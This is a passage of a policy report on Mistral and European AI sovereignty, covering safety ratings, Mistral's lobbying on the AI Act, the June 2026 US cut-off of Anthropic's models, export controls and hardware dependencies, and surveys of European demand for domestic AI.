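American developers have the same problem. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised German song lyrics, which the court treated as copies inside the model. If higher courts adopt that reasoning, a company that downloads a model's weights could also be holding unlawful copies. Some closed services promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers, but a standard open licence such as Apache 2.0 excludes the developer's liability, so users who host a model themselves have less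 protection.

### Safety frameworks and outside ratings

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral, the leading US developers and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish one. By the end of 2025, twelve companies worldwide had done so, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. Mistral made a similar commitment by signing the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, but it only takes effect for models with systemic risk, so the compute estimate for Large 4 matters in practice.

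Three rating projects allow a comparison of AI developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, gives developers one point for each item they disclose from a list of 100. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI regulation, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' risk management.

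| Developer | Code of Practice | Transparency Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 46 | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | Signed | 35 | C+ | 33% |
| Google | Signed | 41 | C | 20% |
| Meta | Not signed | 31 | D | 22% |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 14 | D | 18% |
| Mistral | Signed | 18 | Not rated | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 32 | D | Not rated |
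| Alibaba | Not signed | 26 | D- | Not rated |
| Z.ai | Not signed | Not rated | D | Not rated |

Mistral did badly on transparency. The Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* assessed Medium 3 and gave Mistral no points for the first 25 items, which cover training data and computing power. The average overall score for all 13 companies was 41, and Mistral had scored 55 in the previous edition. Mistral has since become more open about hardware, at least for Large 3 and Large 4.

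DeepSeek scored higher than Mistral even though it signed nothing and got the lower grade for its training summary. It publishes detailed technical papers, including one that gives the number of tokens and GPU-hours for V3, which the estimate for Large 4 above depends on. A European buyer who wants to know how a model was built will sometimes learn more from DeepSeek than from Mistral.

The blanks in Mistral's row are harder to interpret. Raters usually concentrate on the developers of the most capable models, so they may have left Mistral out because they see it as less dangerous. Its absence is not evidence of good practice. SaferAI did rate Mistral in October 2024 and ranked it above only xAI among six companies. All of these ratings are at least a year old and predate Large 4.

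The ratings are based mostly on what companies publish and promise, which is a weak guide to how their models behave. Google scored well above xAI in two of the three ratings, yet FAR.AI broke the safeguards of both companies' models cheaply. The refusal and hijacking tests are more relevant to a company choosing a chatbot. The ratings are more useful to a ministry that expects to depend on a supplier for years and wants to know whether it will report problems.

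### Mistral's lobbying

Mistral has argued for lighter rules since its first year. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in 2023, Mistral opposed binding rules on models and wanted the law to regulate what people do with them. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, argued for this in Paris and Brussels. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for model developers in place of legal duties. The final law kept the duties, but with the exemption for open models.

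Critics objected that only developers can examine a model's training, so exempting them would leave the risk with the smaller European companies that build on their models. The criticism sharpened in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its new flagship as a closed model. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, suggested that the appeal to a European champion had served the interests of American technology companies.

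In July 2025 Mensch joined the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. They argued that the rules were unclear and overlapping and that companies could not prepare in time. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began that August. Mistral signed the Code of Practice in the meantime. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028.

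In *European AI: A playbook to own it*, a policy paper with a foreword by Mensch, Mistral now asks the EU to apply new rules only once the standards and guidelines for them exist, to remove overlaps between the AI Act, the GDPR and five other laws, and to define the thresholds for systemic risk. Mistral argues that duplicate reporting burdens smaller companies most and that legal uncertainty complicates contracts with customers.

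The complaint about overlapping rules is plausible, since a company with a serious security incident may have to report it on different forms under several laws. The other two requests would benefit Mistral more directly. Tying the start of rules to the completion of standards would let slow technical committees delay the law indefinitely. Changing the threshold could exempt Large 4 from the systemic-risk duties, if it does exceed the current one. In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement instead, Uuk reported. Not all of Mistral's customers share its interest in lighter rules. An insurer that builds a claims assistant on Large 4 is responsible for the result, and the documentation the Act requires from Mistral is some of the best evidence the insurer can get about the model.

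## Cases of lost access and Mistral's foreign dependencies

On 12 June 2026 a US government order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's two strongest models without warning. One of them was back in less than three weeks and Anthropic's older models kept working, so few organisations suffered lasting harm. But the order showed that the US can take a commercial model away from its allies. Mistral's open weights protect users against such a cutoff, but the company trains on American chips, has American shareholders and sells partly through American clouds.

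### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Its sister model, Mythos 5, was available only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, or 11:21 pm in Paris, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

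The letter did not explain the threat in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. They pointed out that a Chinese model only slightly less capable was still free to download.

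The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long taken the opposite view of remote access, saying in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

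If remote access counts as an export, a European data centre offers no protection, because the order depends on who uses the model, not where it runs. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note published that month by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, argues that hosting in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a shutdown of American services.

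The department loosened the order on 26 June, letting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, Techzine reported.

### What Europeans lost and how they responded

The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had started using Fable 5 and lost access to it overnight. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, wrote more cautiously that companies were "testing" the model and hospitals "piloting" it, in a post quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*.

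Carns's description is more plausible, since the public had had access to the model for only three days. The Dutch news site IO+ argued in *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) that probably no European company had yet built its whole business on the two models. Customers could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored only slightly lower on the Intelligence Index. The same order six months later would have done more damage, because companies would have had time to build the model into their products.

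Large companies mostly responded by pointing to arrangements they already had. At the VivaTech conference in Paris the following week, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters that they used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Marchandon reports in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* that ChapsVision defines sovereignty as having a credible alternative ready if a supplier cuts it off. Cedrik Neike of Siemens warned against confusing sovereignty with economic self-sufficiency.

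Some of their alternatives were Chinese. Orange compared running a Chinese model on European servers to buying a painting in China and hanging it at home. Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, called European open models "not impressive" and said only Chinese ones were left in the field. He said this four months before Large 4 appeared, and his company earns money from hosting other developers' models.

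Smaller companies may not have had such a mix. Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said that before June almost nobody took the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. He advised companies to reduce their most critical dependencies first, since full independence would be too expensive (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*).

Governments complained but got little. The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026: *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star 2026: *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). Britain asked the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The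 Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, on 17 June, with the heads of the main AI companies as guests. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron explored giving Europeans access through "trusted partners". Washington would decide who counts as trusted. A University of Surrey paper recommended that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other, because a commercial contract cannot bind the US government.

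Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had warned in 2025 that American companies controlled access to their models and that Europe should not let another country have the power to switch off its AI. After the order, he wrote that Mistral exists to keep AI out of centralised control by states or corporations. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* quotes him conceding that "today, we do not yet own the best language models". His warning was accurate, though Mistral had an obvious commercial interest in repeating it.

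### Approval before release

On 26 June, before the controls on Anthropic had ended, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. It said that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The general release came on 9 July, after weeks of postponement, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

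Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government and expressly ruled out compulsory licences. Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. The think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says other developers could reasonably conclude that the government would punish a refusal to cooperate. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it.

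In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. European security agencies need an answer to the second question because they want to test the strongest models before attackers can use them.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already due to receive access to Mythos before the June order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). It began testing Mythos 5 only in September, when Mythos 5.1 was already out. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no reason.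 The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier.

| Model | Who had access during the restriction | Start | When Europeans got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Nobody | 12 June | 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nobody, then approved US organisations | 12 June | September, for ENISA |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of trusted partners | 26 June | 9 July |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Approved partners | 1 September | ENISA and the UK institute were still without it in September |

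The restrictions were short for ordinary customers but lasted much longer for the models best at hacking, which matter most to European security agencies and banks.

### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

The US can also cut off people and organisations through sanctions, which forbid American companies to provide services to anyone listed. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The first person listed was Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

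Microsoft disputed the story's implication, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Khan could still have lost his account, since Microsoft denied only cutting off the court as an institution. It did not make clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him.

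Either way, the cause was American law. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court would respond by replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

In 2019 Adobe announced that it would close accounts in Venezuela to comply with an American sanctions order, but later that month it obtained a licence to continue. According to the French council's note, Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the US sanctioned in 2025, no longer has access to American digital services. Guillou told Le Monde that some banks outside the US also close the accounts of people under sanctions.

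A European supplier might also drop a sanctioned customer if it fears losing its American business or its bank. Mistral does business in the US, so someone at real risk of sanctions would be safer running downloaded weights on their own machine than using a Mistral account.

### Chinese controls and closed Chinese models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The weights of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are already public, so the draft would not affect European copies.

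The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through a website, app or API. It could therefore stop a Chinese developer from installing a closed model in a European data centre while allowing Europeans to send their data to the same model in China. Many European companies would want the model hosted in Europe and have legal reasons to avoid sending their data to China. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

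Developers can also close their models without any order from Beijing. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a service, although it still published smaller ones. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro first and promised to publish the weights later. It seems to have done so, because Arena's December test of open-weight models included K3.1 Pro. A European company that builds on Chinese weights depends on such decisions for each new version.

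The US government could also disrupt Europeans' use of Chinese models. The American AI framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so another measure would have to address Chinese models. A ban on American companies offering these models would affect Europeans who rent them from an American cloud, but not those who run them on a European server.

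### Mistral's suppliers, owners and data centres

Chips are Mistral's most serious foreign dependency. Mistral trained Large 4 on processors that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes, mostly in Taiwan. AMD and Google, two obvious alternatives, are also American. Huawei is a third, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using its Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. European firms such as the Dutch company Axelera make chips for running models, but none sells a comparable processor for training a model as large as Mistral's.

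The US has already considered rationing chips within the EU. A rule issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, let buyers in 18 allied countries, including France and Germany, purchase advanced chips largely without limits but set caps for others, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. It also extended US controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some trained abroad on American chips. Open weights were exempt, and training Large 4 probably took about a sixth of the threshold. A larger, closed Mistral model might have fallen under such a rule.

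Europe has some leverage, because TSMC cannot make Nvidia's best chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. But ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego, so a trade war over chips would hurt both sides quickly.

ASML is also one of Mistral's largest shareholders. It invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 for a stake of about 11%, which later share sales may have diluted. Three American venture capital firms, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, led Mistral's early funding rounds. Nvidia is also a shareholder, and Microsoft invested €15 million in 2024. South Korea's Samsung led the September 2026 round.

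A minority shareholder cannot switch off Mistral's models, but a foreign government could press investors from its country not to put more money into the company, which needs large sums to keep up. Foreign investors could also try to buy control of Mistral, but French law lets the economy ministry block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI.

Customers who use Mistral's models through American clouds could lose access fastest. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to some of the models, and an order to stop would affect their customers the same day. These customers could move to Mistral's own API, but they would need a new contract and new tests, and Large 4's licence leaves them few other hosts. Mistral also publishes its weights on Hugging Face, an American site, so an organisation that wants a copy for emergencies should download it in advance.

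Mistral has reduced its dependence on American clouds by building data centres. Its $830 million loan, announced in March 2026, was to pay for 13,800 Nvidia processors at a 44-megawatt site near Paris. The company plans up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030, which would take more than 300,000 processors at the same power per chip. Newer chips use more power, so the real number would be lower, but Mistral would still need far more Nvidia hardware than it has now.

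Each new data centre therefore gives Mistral more control over who runs its models and makes it a bigger customer of an American supplier. The timings in the table are estimates.

| Link | What a foreign government could stop | When a user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's models on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud | The US could order the cloud company to end access | The same day |
| Mistral's API, processed in Europe | The US could cut off any American subcontractor that Mistral uses | The same day if the subcontractor is essential, otherwise perhaps never |
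| Weights on Hugging Face | The US could block new downloads | At the next download |
| Nvidia chips already in Europe | The US could stop repairs, spare parts and software updates | At the first breakdown, or after some months |
| New Nvidia chips | The US could require licences and refuse them | After a year or more, as Mistral's new models fall behind |
| Foreign shareholders | Their governments could discourage further investment | After years, if at all |
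| Weights on the user's own machines | Nothing, short of seizing the machines | Never |

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches and should not have any. If so, the US could not use one to disable chips already in Europe. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would require advanced chips for export to have a way of verifying their location. This would not let the US disable the chips, but it would give the US a better idea of where to apply other measures.

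For users in Britain, Switzerland or Norway, Mistral is itself a foreign supplier. France or the EU could restrict exports of a future Mistral model with strong hacking abilities.

### Why downloaded weights keep working

Users who have downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own machines without contacting the developer. A copy of Large 4 downloaded in November 2026 will therefore give answers of the same quality in 2030 on the same hardware and software. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish weights, which leaves governments only certain chokepoints.

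The hardware does not last as well. At 8 bits, Large 4 only just fits on eight Nvidia H200 chips, so it cannot run at that setting if one breaks. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one of the eight fails is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. After a failure, the user could switch to 4 bits with some loss of quality, but a hospital that relied on the system would want a spare chip on hand.

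The model also becomes outdated in other ways. It has no information about events after its training unless the user connects it to a search tool or trains it further. Attackers find new ways to exploit it, and the developer may stop fixing older models. Other people can keep improving the software that runs the model, much of which is open source, but training a successor takes a lot of computing power. Downloaded weights protect a user from a sudden cut-off for years, but Europe could still fall behind if it can no longer buy chips.

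### How likely another cut-off is

Many people in business consider a long American cut-off of Europe unlikely. American companies would lose customers they need. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to pay for training and data centres, which gives Europe at least a little influence. Anthropic says its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year, according to Birchall. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could let Chinese rivals win foreign markets. Even the French council, which wants Europe to depend less on the US, thinks a large or lasting shutdown of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting is unlikely.

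The events of June partly support this view, since the government retreated within three weeks and the order hurt Americans as much as Europeans. But that harm did not stop the government from issuing the order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile, and organisations cannot count on a quick reversal when policy is unpredictable. Even Britain, one of America's closest allies, could not get an exemption.

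It matters whether the order came from a dispute with one company or was the start of a policy. Birchall reports the suspicion that it had more to do with Anthropic, which the president had attacked before, than with foreigners. But OpenAI had no such dispute and still limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That makes a policy more likely, though so far ordinary customers have faced delays of two or three weeks, not a permanent loss of access.

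For most companies, this risk is a reason to keep Mistral as a fallback rather than to move all their work to it. Users who lost Fable 5 dropped four points on the Intelligence Index for 19 days, assuming they went back to Opus 4.8. Companies that moved to Large 4 would always be using a model 32 points behind Opus 5.5 on the current version of the index. The two figures come from different versions of the index, but the difference is large enough to matter for hard work. Where Large 4 is good enough, companies lose little by moving to it and remove the risk.

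A company can rely on a fallback only if it has already run its real tasks through the second model, because instructions written for Claude may produce worse results with Large 4. It also needs software that can send requests to either model, and an existing contract for the second model or a downloaded copy of it. An organisation that could end up on a sanctions list has a stronger reason to make the self-hosted model its main one, because it might never get the American service back. So does one that uses AI in weapons or emergency services, because it could not wait three weeks for access to return.

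## Surveys of what Europeans say they want

Large majorities of Europeans say they want more European technology. Far fewer companies say so when the question includes a higher price or a weaker product. German companies want AI from Germany much more often than AI from France, Mistral's home country. Most surveys ask about technology in general, not AI models, and many sponsors sell European products or lobby for the technology industry.

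### Which countries German companies prefer

Bitkom's research arm phoned 603 German companies with at least 20 employees between early July and mid-August 2026 and asked which countries or regions they would prefer their AI to come from. According to Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026), published on 2 November, 96% would prefer to use AI from Germany, and the US had lost favour.

IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026) gives the results for other countries. The 2025 figures come from Bitkom's *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) and cover 604 companies. Bitkom (2024) asked only companies that used or planned to use generative AI, so the first column is less comparable.

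| Preferred origin of AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| France | No separate figure | 38% | 46% |
| Other EU countries | 48% for the EU | 40% | 43% |
| US | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| China | 14% | 18% | 12% |

Companies could name several countries, so "prefer" here is closer to "would gladly use". Since 96% named Germany and 41% named the US, at least 37% named both. In 2025, more companies named Japan (43%) than France, and none would consider AI from Russia.

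A sample of about 600 companies has a margin of error of roughly four points, so chance probably doesn't explain the ten-point fall in support for the US, but it could explain the small rise for other EU countries. The wording also changed. Bitkom (2025) had companies rate each country as preferred, possible or out of the question. But a change of wording would probably move all foreign countries in the same direction, and France gained eight points while the US lost ten.

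The 2026 interviews began days after Anthropic's Fable 5 came back on sale, so the June cut-off may have influenced some answers. It cannot explain the whole decline, because the US had already lost ground in 2025. Bitkom's *Großes Interesse an Künstlicher Intelligenz aus Deutschland* (2023) found that every company using AI or planning to use it considered American suppliers acceptable. "Acceptable" is an easier test than "preferred", so the real decline since 2023 is smaller than the drop from 100% to 41% suggests.

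The survey is less encouraging for Mistral than the headline implies. Fewer than half of the companies named France, and in the same round of interviews none reported using Mistral's models, according to Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026). German companies that want a general-purpose model from their own country have few options besides Aleph Alpha's. Some respondents may have been thinking of German business software, which can run on an American model.

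Many of the companies had never bought AI. In 2025 all 604 rated supplier countries, but only 36% used AI, and 17% said AI was not an issue for them. The headline figures also combine firms of 20 people with large corporations, which may have departments for buying software.

### What companies would give up

In the 2026 survey, 96% of companies preferred German AI, but 64% would not accept a drawback such as a higher price or fewer functions to get it. Ralf Wintergerst, Bitkom's president, said in 2025 that German suppliers would succeed only if they matched foreign ones on performance and price.

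For *Deutsche Cloud* (2026), Bitkom also asked 603 companies what they would put up with to get a cloud service (computing and storage rented over the internet) that processes data only in Germany and protects it from foreign access. It ran the survey between the end of March and mid-May 2026, before the June order.

| Drawback the company would accept | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer waits for new functions | 12% | 25% |
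| Worse usability or service | 6% | 17% |
| Loss of some functions | 8% | 14% |
| A price 10 to 20% higher | 7% | 12% |
| No drawback at all | 65% | 58% |

Companies' willingness to make each sacrifice rose sharply in a year but remained low, especially their willingness to pay more. Yet when Bitkom asked the same companies what they required of a cloud supplier, 61% called its country of origin essential and only 40% called low cost essential. Respondents can call something essential without giving anything up, whereas a question about a 10 to 20% surcharge makes them think about a budget.

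Only 8% of companies preferred an American cloud, while 41% in the later survey preferred American AI. The questions differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that companies know German cloud suppliers from experience, since more than half already use one. In AI, the strongest products are American, so choosing a German supplier would mean giving up more.

Survey answers about cloud services are only a rough guide to AI, because switching involves different sacrifices. A company that moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 pays less per token but gets a weaker model. The 14% who would give up functions are therefore a better guide to Mistral's prospects than the 12% who would pay more. Even the 14% figure is imperfect, because getting more wrong answers from a model is different from losing a few cloud functions.

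### Surveys of companies in other countries

The market research firm Xerfi surveyed 700 decision-makers at large and smaller companies in France, Germany, Italy and Spain about digital tools in general. It did the survey for Namirial, an Italian company that sells electronic signatures. The results appeared in France in early December 2026, in Essirart's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026).

| Country | European origin matters | European products can compete with others |
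|---|---|---|
| Italy | 67% | 76% |
| France | 61% | 71% |
| Germany | 59% | 58% |
| Spain | 58% | 71% |

If Xerfi split the sample evenly, each country had about 175 respondents and a margin of error of around seven points. The differences between France, Germany and Spain in the first column would then be too small to be reliable. The Germans' lower confidence in European products is more reliable, at least compared with the Italians'. In France, confidence rose 12 points in a year. Namirial benefits if managers think European suppliers are good enough. A manager can think European products "can compete" without thinking they are as good.

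Namirial's 59% for Germany and Bitkom's 87% both measure how many companies care about a supplier's origin. Bitkom asked whether the country of origin mattered, so a manager who wants to avoid only Chinese suppliers could say yes. Namirial asked specifically about European origin, which fewer managers consider important.

About half of British businesses said that fears about AI made them want more control over their data, Hale reported on 17 September in *Half of UK businesses say AI fears mean they want more control* (2026). These businesses do not necessarily want a European supplier, because they could also get that control by self-hosting an American or Chinese model.

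An Austrian survey more clearly separates control over data from where providers are based. KMU Forschung Austria (2026) asked companies in the information and consulting sector what mattered for their digital sovereignty. Control over data was very important to 76%, and cybersecurity and resilience to 73%. Only 44% said the same about having cloud providers in Austria or the EU, and 47% about technological independence. These companies work with information for a living, so they probably know more about the subject than the average company.

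BCG's *How AI Sovereignty Is Reshaping Europe's Technology Strategy*, based on a survey with Statista in April and May 2026, found that European companies broadly agree that sovereignty matters but differ beyond that. BCG is a consultancy that advises companies on such strategies.

### What citizens want

The largest survey of citizens is the European Commission's Eurobarometer on digital policy. Interviewers carried it out in February and March 2026, before the June order. The Spanish website Woman Digital lists the main results:

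- 82% thought the EU should reduce its dependence on digital technologies from other countries.
- 85% thought the EU should give priority to investment in digital services developed and controlled in Europe.
- 58% would switch to an EU-based provider even at slightly higher cost.

The Commission sponsors the survey and makes the policies the survey asks about. Belgians largely shared these views, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. Trindade Pereira's *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (2026), published by Euronews in June, contrasts the wish for independence with an estimate that about 80% of Europe's digital infrastructure and technology comes from outside the EU.

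A later poll for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, mentioned AI explicitly. *Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa* (2026) reports that 67% of people across the EU favoured European AI applications, social media and other digital services. The question covered these together, so the 67% may include people who only wanted European social media.

In another poll, almost two-thirds of Europeans supported replacing US technology. Yet only 11% of French respondents had heard anything about their country's plans to rely less on American companies, the journalist Mark Scott reported for Tech Policy Press. People can have sincere opinions on subjects they have barely followed, but those opinions change easily once they hear about costs.

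NielsenIQ surveyed Poles for the Digital Poland Foundation, which promotes digital technology. According to the foundation's *Seven out of ten Poles are willing to pay extra* (2026), 71% would pay more for "domestic or European" technology. This wording combines two wishes that Bitkom's survey shows are quite different. Someone who would pay more for Polish software would count as a supporter of European technology even if they saw no reason to favour a French company over an American one.

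### Surveys by interested companies

A June 2026 survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email and storage as an alternative to American services, covered 3,000 people in Britain, France and Germany. TechSpot's *Many Europeans would avoid companies that rely on US tech firms* (2026) reports that 45% would avoid businesses that store their data with US companies, and 65% thought small European businesses should prioritise European tools. TechSpot noted that Proton has an obvious interest in the findings.

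Proton's 45% and the Eurobarometer's 58% measure different things, although TechRadar presented them as consistent. The Eurobarometer question is about people changing their own provider. Proton asked whether people would avoid a business, such as a shop, because of where it keeps its customer records, which most shoppers can't easily find out.

An earlier survey by Proton asked whether people would prefer European apps if they matched American ones on price, usability and features. In France 71% said yes, in Germany 70% and in Britain 57%. Even with those differences removed, more than four in ten British respondents did not choose the European apps.

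An April 2026 survey by BSA, a software lobby group with large American members, supports the opposite policy (BSA, 2026). Europeans in the survey judged technology mainly on quality, price and security, and by about 2.5 to 1 they favoured freedom of choice and openness in deciding on technology providers. The same person could easily give this answer and also tell the Eurobarometer that Europe should be less dependent, because neither question requires a choice between the two aims.

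### Whether people have heard of Mistral

Bitkom asked AI users in Germany which AI products they knew and used, and its *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) includes results for Mistral's Le Chat. According to Wintergerst's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Bitkom phoned 1,003 people aged 16 and over between mid-February and mid-March 2026, with a margin of error of three points for the whole sample. It put the question to the 579 who used AI.

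| Product | Use it | Know it but do not use it | Do not know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71% | 21% | 5% |
| Gemini | 50% | 31% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 8% | 18% | 69% |
| Claude | 5% | 19% | 72% |
| Le Chat | 4% | 13% | 77% |

Only about one AI user in six had heard of Le Chat. Of those who had, roughly a quarter used it, about the same share as for Claude. The number of Le Chat users was small, about 23 people (4% of 579), but the results suggest that Mistral's main problem with the German public was low awareness of Le Chat rather than rejection by people who knew it. Mistral may since have lost some of this recognition by renaming the product Vibe.

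In the same survey, 67% of all respondents said they would like to use AI from Germany, 65% thought the EU should develop an AI, and 72% thought Germany depended too much on the US for AI. Respondents said how far they agreed with each statement, a format that raises such figures because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Asking people to choose between two opposing statements reduces the problem.

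Performance also seems to matter more than privacy to people who pay for AI themselves. Bitkom reported in May 2026 that 67% of Germans who pay for AI did so to get more capable models, while 38% cited better data protection. Effort is another obstacle. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Desire for more software from Europe* describes a Bitkom survey in which many Germans were interested in European software but often thought switching was too much hassle.

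### How to measure what people would sacrifice

All these answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose. The table compares questions that mention a price or another condition.

| Respondents | Condition in the question | Would choose or accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers in France, Germany and Britain | A European app as good and as cheap as the American one | 71%, 70% and 57% |
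| EU citizens | An EU provider at slightly higher cost | 58% |
| Polish public | Paying more for domestic or European technology | 71% |
| German companies | Some drawback in return for German AI | 36% at most |
| German companies | A German cloud that costs 10 to 20% more | 12% |

The respondents and products differ, so the table cannot isolate the effect of price. But support is by far the lowest for the question that includes a percentage. "Slightly higher" can mean 50 cents to one person and €5 to another, and people who agree to pay more in general often refuse a specific amount.

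A conjoint experiment would give a better answer. Researchers repeatedly show each person two products that differ at random in features such as origin, monthly price and the share of tasks the model gets right, and ask them to choose one. Because several features change at once, respondents have to trade them off, and it is less obvious which answer would please the interviewer.

The researchers then estimate how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. A common model gives the probability that a person chooses product A over product B as:

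probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(appeal of B − appeal of A))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that European origin adds 0.6 to a chatbot's appeal, each extra euro a month subtracts 0.1, and each 10 percentage points of correct answers add 0.5. People would then pay €6 a month more for European origin (0.6 ÷ 0.1), or accept about 12 percentage points fewer correct answers. If two chatbots cost the same and were equally good, 65% of people would choose the European one. If the European one gave 30 percentage points fewer correct answers, only 29% would. Surveys of the same people could therefore find a large majority for the European chatbot or only a minority, depending on the difference in quality they described.

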